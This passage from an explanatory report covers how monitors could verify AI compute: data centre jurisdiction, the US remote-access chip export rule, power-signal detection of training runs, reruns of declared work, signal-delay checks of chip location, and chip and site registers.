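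Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate data centres accounting for about 53% of the investment. That is slightly too high, because it includes all of the Chinese companies' 5%, even though some of their data centres are in China. The 36% of investment with no identified operator creates a much larger uncertainty. American companies' share could be anywhere from 48%, if they ran none of it, to 84%, if they ran all of it.

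The researchers also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add American operators' share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This calculation uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, although land, labour and chips cost different amounts in different countries. The result could also be too high because little information is public about Chinese data centres, which are less likely to have American operators. Jurisdiction also does not guarantee control, because the host government may object and the operator may have to choose which government to obey.

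The registry's definition of "operator" covers companies that run data centres and companies that provide cloud services. At Abilene, that would include both Crusoe and Oracle. A monitor would do better to record them separately, because Crusoe could cut the power to a building, while Oracle would know which customers were using its chips.

### How control can change without moving a chip

Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the rules did not clearly prevent Chinese companies from renting these chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according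 to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Renting can give a company most of the benefit of owning chips. The customer sends its data and programs over the internet and gets the results back, while the chips stay in their racks. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, customs records would correctly show that the chips went to Malaysia, and satellite images would show the same building before and after the rental began.

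An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

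The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips

That is less than 0.1% of Abilene's computing capacity of about a million H100e. A restricted customer could pass the threshold while using a tiny part of a large site.

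#### What a data centre has to know

To comply with the rule, a data centre has to know much more about its customers than the name on each contract:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies
- whether the customer is training or supplying AI models for a restricted company
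- how much computing power each restricted company receives, including from other data centres that share the work.

Chip suppliers must ask for this information. If a data centre will not or cannot provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

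The rule also covers chips already in use. Suppose Harrow Lane is outside the United States, and the investment fund that owns its chips wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The fund or the operator would need a licence, even though the chips would not move. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

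How much of a facility each customer uses can also have legal consequences. According to Katten, the bureau says an earlier rule already requires a licence if a restricted company remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's capacity. An operator that could not tell whether such a company used 45% or 55% of its chips would not know whether the rule applied.

#### What the rule leaves uncertain

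A restricted company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among data centres. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it would have 7,000, but no single site would exceed the limit. The rule does add together "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The company might therefore break the rule if it used all ten sites for one training run, but perhaps not if it ran a separate job at each. Each operator would see only its own contract, so a monitor would need records from several companies to notice the pattern.

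The bureau's legal authority is also open to question. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts.

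Even if the rule survives, it will not create a public list of who rents chips, and data centres and their suppliers will hold most of the customer information. The US government will receive monthly reports on some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if the recipient has an American parent. Each report must include the quantity of chips, their destination and the ultimate parents of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports describe the chips at the time of sale, so they could be out of date as soon as the recipient finds a new customer.

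Host governments may collect their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help a monitor estimate how many chips a site has and how busy they are, but the monitor would still need the operator's contracts to identify the customers.

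## How can a monitor tell what a facility is used for?

A customer's name is only a clue to what a data centre's chips are doing. A monitor has to find out whether the data centre holds AI chips and, if so, whether they are training models, serving users or idle.

### AI chips or other computers

Satellite images help a little in recognising AI chips, because they show heavy cooling equipment, but a cryptocurrency mine can look much the same. The images hardly help in telling training from serving, because both use the same chips and cooling. At most, a thermal image can show that a site is probably idle.

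A company that says its building is a cryptocurrency mine can prove that it mines. Mining means searching for numbers that satisfy a mathematical rule. Baker and colleagues point out that finding one takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check it almost instantly. A monitor could compare the mine's results with what machines drawing the same amount of power should produce, but it would still have to make sure that the results came from that building.

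AI chips can also run physics or weather simulations, so finding them does not prove that a site does AI work. If an inspector found 40,000 H100s at Harrow Lane, the invented data centre registered for weather forecasting, that would not disprove the registered use. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared use makes sense for the organisation, and give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations. The owner could also remove the ambiguity by moving simulations to ordinary processors.

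### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. They calculate how to adjust the model, then exchange their results before starting the next round. Power use is high during the calculation and falls by about 30% during the exchange, and each cycle takes about a second. When chips serve users, requests arrive at irregular times and the software regroups them at every step, so power use rises and falls without a steady rhythm.

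Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use. In each simulation, one large job took 90% of the power available for AI work, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was either training or serving, and a detector had to identify which from five minutes of power readings.

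The rhythm drifts, which makes it harder to find. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip can slow the whole cycle. The detector therefore splits the readings into overlapping 16-second stretches, measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one stretch to the next. Sonar operators and physicists searching for gravitational waves use the same technique.

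The detector found at least 96% of the training runs at every level of drift tested, and it raised false alarms in 1% of the simulations where the large job was serving rather than training. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, because each reading then blends the high and low parts of the cycle.

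A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that only serves users would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings from a whole day into one verdict. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this produced three false alarms. An operator can sometimes hide a training run from the detector, but the most effective disguise nearly doubled the computing the run needed.

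The main weakness of the study is its simulated data. The training simulation uses a published model based on real measurements, but the researchers built the serving simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real serving is more regular than the simulation, false alarms will be more common. Bulk jobs that process many requests together, with no user waiting, may have a cycle much like that of training. A chip's power management can also produce a slow, regular signal.

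Some data centres may install batteries to protect the grid from these swings in power. The batteries could smooth out the swings, so the monitor would need a meter between the batteries and the chips. The rhythm of the swings also does not show how large a training run is, which matters if an agreement allows small runs.

#### Measurements on a single chip

Real measurements exist for single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from the recordings could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing non-AI work, even for AI models that were not in the recordings it learned from. The clearest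 sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model.

A monitor may not have examples of every kind of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this problem by recording an H200 only during its declared work, which was serving or idling. A program then flagged anything that looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

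At a site with 100,000 chips, that rate would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor would have to watch a small sample of chips or wait for stronger evidence before acting. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work, because with a faulty one the program can miss training and give no warning. The monitor can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

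Both experiments used one type of chip, and both needed a probe beside it. A meter on the site's main supply needs much less access, but the evidence for it comes only from simulations.

### Six layers of verification

Power measurements belong to one of six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025. The layers are meant to check compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Each should eventually be able to do this by itself, so that a violator would have to get past all six.

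| Layer | What it observes | Access it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip uses | Chips with secure, trusted features | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices on the site's network links | Needs new equipment and better ways to analyse the data |
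| Analogue sensors | Power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Sensors near the chips, and a secure place to rerun declared work | Can be added to existing sites, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Private, regular contact with staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Permission to question staff | Could start soon |
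| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | No cooperation from the site | Already in use |

Security features in the chips would give the monitor the most information about how a facility is used, but they are hard to make secure. Researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of several leading chip companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so a serious flaw could require replacing millions of chips.

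A network tap on a link between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the monitor would have to take samples or analyse the data as it passed instead of storing it all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the links between the data centre and the outside world. A device would calculate a hash of everything that passed, which is a short code that changes if the data changes. The company would keep the data and the monitor would keep the hashes. If the monitor later asked for the data behind a hash, the company could not substitute other data without being caught.

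This would not stop secret training inside the building, but it would make sending the finished model out over the network hard. The monitor would still need to guard against someone carrying the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Analogue sensors are easier to add to existing sites, but precise monitoring might require one for each chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

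The three layers that rely on people and intelligence need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send staff to an office the monitor controls, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Relying on witnesses may work less well if AI reduces the number of people a project needs.

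Staff can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers, because someone has to tamper with the chip or sensor. The layers are therefore most useful together. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to these layers.

### Rerunning declared work

A monitor can test a company's account of its work by repeating part of it. For a training run, this could work as follows:

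1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It also keeps the code and data used between checkpoints.
2. The company gives the monitor a hash of each file, so it cannot change the files later without detection.
3. The monitor chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. A secure computer loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
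5. The monitor compares the result with the company's next checkpoint. If they differ by more than small rounding errors, something in the declaration is wrong.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for customers who pay a company to adapt an AI model. The customer receives the hashes and can later choose which parts of the work to rerun.

The monitor only needs to repeat a small share of the run. If a fraction *p* of the intervals are false and the monitor checks *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false interval is:

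1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose that 5% of the intervals are false.

| Intervals checked | Chance of finding a false one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

In a run with 10,000 equal intervals, 60 checks would repeat only 0.6% of the work. A larger run would need no more checks if the same share of its intervals were false, but a smaller false share would require more. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that finding a 0.1% false share with 96% probability takes 3,200 checks. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to catch a single false interval, such as a point where someone has joined the records of two different runs. To catch these, Baker and colleagues suggest testing every interval with methods that take less compute.

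#### Whether results can be reproduced

One objection to rerunning a company's computations is that AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. If a monitor has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest company could hide some changes within that tolerance.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that small differences between a computation and its rerun are largely avoidable when chips are serving users. Repeated runs matched exactly if they used the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and processed the same number of requests together. The exceptions came from certain software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The company would have to record how many requests were processed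 together at each step, but most of the other details rarely change. A rerun could then give a clear pass or fail. The experiments did not cover training, where the monitor may still have to allow for small differences.

#### Work that the company leaves out

A monitor can also check non-AI work by rerunning it. If Harrow Lane's operator declared a weather simulation, it could save the state of the simulated atmosphere every hour, and the monitor could rerun the simulation for a few of those hours. Invented forecasts would probably fail this check. But if the operator ran real forecasts on a tenth of the chips and trained an AI model on the rest, every rerun would still match.

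The monitor therefore also has to check that the declared work accounts for the site's capacity. In a 30-day month, 40,000 H100s provide 28.8 million chip-hours. If the forecasts needed only 3 million, the operator would have to explain the other 25.8 million. Some of the gap might have an innocent explanation, because chips can sit idle or run inefficiently. Depending on the work, an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed.

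Measuring the site's total energy use is a poor way to close this gap without rerunning the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect energy meter could fail to rule out. The energy each operation needs depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can control. In the worst case, based on measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format.

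If the monitor could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9% at best. This is a large improvement but may not be enough for a strict agreement. At a site with 100,000 H100e, 5.9% of peak capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement allows no more than that for a whole training run.

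### Inspections and secrets

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. When the paper appeared in November 2024, most of the methods it reviews still needed years of research, but inspections could start immediately. An inspector can identify the type of chip in a rack, but not what the chip is running.

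Inspectors can also check what the chips can do together. Servers exchange far more data when training a model together than when sending text to users. The paper suggests grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still serve text but would be inefficient in a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had changed the links, which is easier than identifying every job. However, the owner could no longer use the site for large training runs, even legal ones.

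To learn more, the monitor needs access to the company's models, code and data. Companies have good reasons to refuse. A rival that obtained a copy of a model could use it without paying to train it, and the data may include users' private conversations. Governments also worry that foreign inspectors could learn about military work or leave behind a device for spying or sabotage.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to limit these risks:

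- **Trusted clusters.** The monitor supplies and guards a small group of computers for rerunning declared work. The company controls what leaves the building and can limit it to an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail".
- **Jointly checked devices.** Both sides agree on a simple, open design for sensors and taps. The company can take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions, and the devices have no internet connection.
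- **Escorted visits.** The company's staff accompany inspectors, who read the sensor records on the site and do not take them away.
- **Confidential Computing.** Security features in a chip allow only an agreed program to use the data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy technology group OpenMined.

A pass-or-fail result protects secrets well, but it gives the two sides little information for resolving a disagreement. A human inspector could design further tests, but would learn more about the company's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might design the tests instead, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Both sides would need to trust that system, so part of the problem would shift to verifying the system itself.

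These remedies work better for commercial secrets than for military ones. A company may accept a test that reveals only whether its training run was legal, while a government may not want to admit that a military project exists. An agreement could exempt some military computing, but prohibited training could then happen at any exempt site.

### How long a finding stays true

Switching AI chips from serving users to training models takes only a change of software, whereas converting a building usually takes physical work, as with the one in Minab, Iran, that had become a school before a strike hit it in 2026. In Kimpson's experiment, the chip switched to training for periods of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. A site could therefore begin training a prohibited model within a day of an inspection, with no change to the building.

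Occasional visits are a weak defence against this. Suppose a site does prohibited training on 10% of days, and inspectors make one surprise visit a month, which always detects the training if it is under way. They would have a 72% chance of catching it within a year. If the operator knew the dates in advance, the chance could be close to zero.

Continuous measurements can cover the time between visits. Stored hashes also let a monitor later test what a company said it was doing on a particular day. For strict limits, these records need very few gaps, since a prohibited run could finish within hours at the largest sites.

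A site record's entry on use should give the period the evidence covers, the method and the date of the next check. Harrow Lane's might read: "Serving users, 23–29 November 2026, power meter and sample reruns, next check 6 December." The monitor would need new measurements to know whether the site was still serving users after 29 November.

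## Can the chips themselves confirm where they are?

Operators can move chips to another site between inspections, and a monitor would like to detect this remotely. Modern AI chips can identify themselves over a network. If a computer at a known location measures how long a chip takes to respond, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two.

Most of the interest in verifying location through the chips themselves comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

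### How a delay limits the distance

A location check has three steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

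Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most about 100 km of distance:

Greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Suppose an exporter is licensed to send a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and three servers check that the chip is there. The times in this example are invented.

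| Server | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Round trip | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 310 km | 5 ms | 500 km |
| Penang, Malaysia | About 290 km | 4 ms | 400 km |
| Bangkok, Thailand | About 1,190 km | 16 ms | 1,600 km |

The chip must be inside all three circles. The Singapore circle ends more than 1,400 km short of the Chinese island of Hainan, so the chip is not in China. The Penang circle rules out Singapore, which is almost 600 km away. That leaves much of peninsular Malaysia, but also part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, so the check cannot show which of the two countries the chip is in. The Bangkok circle does not narrow the area further, and on its own it would not have ruled out southern China.

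Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. If messages between Penang and Kuala Lumpur went through Singapore, the round trip might take 9 ms, which would raise the distance limit from 400 to 900 km. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also raises the limit. These delays make the circle larger, but the chip is always inside it.

An owner can add delay to prevent the monitor from confirming a chip's location, but cannot make a distant chip look close. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 ms to answer a query from there over fibre. A late reply justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling.

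Some location systems try to narrow the circle by assuming that traffic moves at typical internet speeds. A smuggler with a direct private cable could exceed those speeds and make a chip appear closer than it is. The limit of 100 km per millisecond is much harder to exceed, though microwave links through air are faster than fibre and could raise it to about 150 km. In the example, the chip would then be within 750 km of Singapore, which still rules out China.

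The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign, to show that the chip is not in China.

### What a location check cannot show

A successful check shows that a device using a particular chip's key responded from somewhere in a region, but it does not identify the building. If Harrow Lane's owner moved half of its racks to a town 20 km away, the shortest possible round-trip time would change by at most 0.2 ms, which ordinary variation in network traffic could hide.

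The check also reveals nothing about the chip's owner or its work, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

Chips cannot respond to a location check while they are in a crate or a warehouse. When a chip does not respond, someone has to find out whether it is broken, switched off, in a data centre with no outside connection, or running in another country on a closed network.

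### Why the key must stay in the chip

If a smuggler copied the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could use the key to reply in the chip's place. The signature would be correct and the reply would arrive in 5 ms, so the server could not detect the substitution.

Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into the chip during manufacture and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before starting, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A key in a separate part of the server would be less secure, because a smuggler could leave that part behind. Giving every chip its own key also helps, since a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only one chip. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be far more serious.

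Ansari says delay-based checks using existing chips are achievable in the near term, but versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. He argues that chips should be required to show signs of tampering, since none can resist every attack by a state. Inspectors would then have to examine some of the chips for these signs.

The landmark servers need protection too, because an attacker who controlled one could report false response times. In a treaty between rival states, each side would also want servers that the other side's companies do not run.

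### The September 2026 assessment

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that could be in place within about a year to enforce American export rules. The table gives their ratings of five ways to check a chip's location.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | No information until the chip is installed and connected |
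| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and staff can stage what inspectors see |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a chip register and secure places to receive chips |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | AI can fake video |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | People can forge documents |

The "high" rating for signal delay is a judgement rather than a test result. Researchers have demonstrated only a rudimentary version of the method, on H100 chips. Nobody has published a trial in which skilled opponents tried to fool a large network of servers.

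Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s at 2025 prices. An earlier study, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

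Avellar and Grunewald recommend using signal delay for continuous checks and saving video tours and inspections for chips that give suspicious results. This is sensible because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has few inspectors.

#### Satellite positioning

A GPS or other satellite navigation receiver can give a position to within a few metres, enough to identify a building. But AI chips do not contain one, and the signals are too weak to receive reliably inside a metal rack in a large building. An owner could put an antenna on the roof, but the antenna's position would not prove where the chips were. A nearby transmitter can also imitate satellite signals. Ansari considers signal delay harder to fake than GPS or radio tags, because faking it would require sending a signal faster than light.

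#### Checking serial numbers

An inspector can establish which building the chips are in by reading their serial numbers, but it is hard to know that the numbers belong to real chips.

In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly shipped servers to China and then set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for an inspection, during which one of the men posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

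Inspectors can detect a dummy server by asking for a signed reply from a chip while they stand beside it, because a dummy server cannot produce one. The signature confirms which chip it is, and the inspector can see which building it is in.

Officials could also check chips without a visit by choosing serial numbers at random and asking the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already have routines for removing chips because some need replacing. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed replacement each year.

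### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

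On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

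The bill does not specify a method. Inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The law's usefulness will depend on which method is chosen, because a company's statement that its chips are still in Malaysia is only another declaration. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found signal-delay checks to be the cheapest of the three.

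### What chip makers have built and opposed

Nvidia's position has changed a good deal. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the company over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off switch (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

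In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and verify the chips' locations. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, and the chip signs them with its built-in certificate, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Nvidia's servers then check the results.

The company's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, was still opposed in March 2026, when it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

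On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, with the results available for government audits. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips from all makers in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The new requirement will increase the number of chips covered, but it does not apply to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

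*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters the company already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security. This is easier for Google than it would be for a government, because Google controls the buildings as well as the chips.

### Privacy and security

Critics worry that a feature that responds to outside requests could also give attackers a way in. Supporters reply that the chips already send out readings such as temperature, so a location check adds little risk. The check also doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, and the Chip Security Act would not create that ability. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae. Foreign customers who fear an American off switch therefore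 have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards one.

Companies also fear exposing what they do with their chips. A delay measurement reveals little about this, but Fleet Intelligence also collects power readings. Experiments on single chips have shown that detailed power readings can be used to distinguish training from other work. A system designed to protect privacy would send only the signed reply and the time it took.

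The technology trade group ITI objected that one version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting customers' computing tasks to the US government. The group warned in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that this would further damage foreign trust in American technology. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would do the checking themselves and that data centres with no outside connection could use periodic inspections instead. That answers the concern about location but not the one about workloads. Congress could settle the workload concern by limiting what officials may collect.

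Another objection is that determined smugglers would get around the software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for commercial smugglers but weaker for a government with the resources to attack the keys.

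### How two registers can check each other

No government has a complete register of chips or sites. American export records show how many chips a company has sent to a place over the years, but not how many are there now.

Suppose the fund that owns Harrow Lane's 40,000 H100s sells 2,000 of them to a data centre abroad, listed as DC-0902.

| Stage | Chip register | Site register | Warning sign |
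|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | 2,000 serial numbers at Harrow Lane | 40,000 chips at Harrow Lane | DC-0902 has too little power for the order |
| In transit | 2,000 marked "in transit", with a deadline | 38,000 chips at Harrow Lane | Some of the 2,000 still answer from near Harrow Lane |
| After the deadline | 2,000 at DC-0902 | 2,000 chips and about 2 MW at DC-0902 | Only 1,900 answer from the new region |

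Each register can reveal errors that the other does not. The chip register might show a valid sale to DC-0902, while the site register shows that the building has only 0.5 MW of IT power, enough to run about 500 of the chips. Conversely, DC-0902 could correctly report 2,000 chips, but their serial numbers could be registered to another site.

The deadline matters because signal checks do not work during shipping. Without one, 100 chips could stay "in transit" for years.

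This might have helped in a recent case. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai, and Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If a register had assigned those chips to a Malaysian site, the monitor would have expected replies from the region by a certain date. If no replies came, it would have had a list of missing serial numbers and an address to visit.

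Comparing the two registers works only if their entries come from different sources. If officials filled in both from the seller's delivery note, the registers would agree even if the chips had gone somewhere else. At least one of the entries has to come from an inspector who saw the chips or a server that timed their replies.

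## What goes wrong when a facility is renamed, sold or moved?

An accurate site record can be wrong a year later. Companies rename data centres, sell them, find new tenants and move chips, and they rarely have to tell the people who keep public databases. Treaties handle this by setting deadlines for reporting changes. Without such a requirement, a record stays wrong until its keeper notices the change.

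| Change | Usual error | What the register then contains |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Double counting, or a lost history | Two entries for one building, or a new entry with no past |
| New owner or tenant | Outdated label | The right place with the wrong company |
| Division | Lost history, or double counting | New entries with no past, or the parts listed beside an unchanged original |
| Merger | Double counting | The combined site and its former parts |
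| Conversion | Outdated label | A factory where there is now a data centre |
| Relocation of equipment | A record that points to the wrong place | Chips listed in a building they have left |

Counting a renamed facility twice can hide missing chips. Suppose a monitor compares the chips at known sites with factory output, and the register lists Harrow Lane's 40,000 H100s under both its old name and its new one. The total is 40,000 too high, so 40,000 other chips could disappear without causing a shortfall.

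If a facility's history is lost, officials can miss its past behaviour. For example, if inspectors found unexplained power use at Harrow Lane in 2025, and a new owner registered the building as Mill Road Computing in 2026, an official who looked up Mill Road would find a new site with no record of past problems.

### Colossus 1 in Memphis

The building that houses Colossus 1 has been through several of these changes since 2022. CommercialSearch's *Phoenix Investors Affiliate Buys 785 KSF Memphis Facility* reports that the appliance maker Electrolux stopped production there that year and moved the work to Springfield, Tennessee. An affiliate of the property company Phoenix Investors then bought the building. A record tied to the Electrolux name would now give Springfield as the location, and one tied to the building might still describe a factory.

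xAI began converting the factory into a data centre in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Epoch AI now lists the chip owner as SpaceXAI. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's computing capacity.

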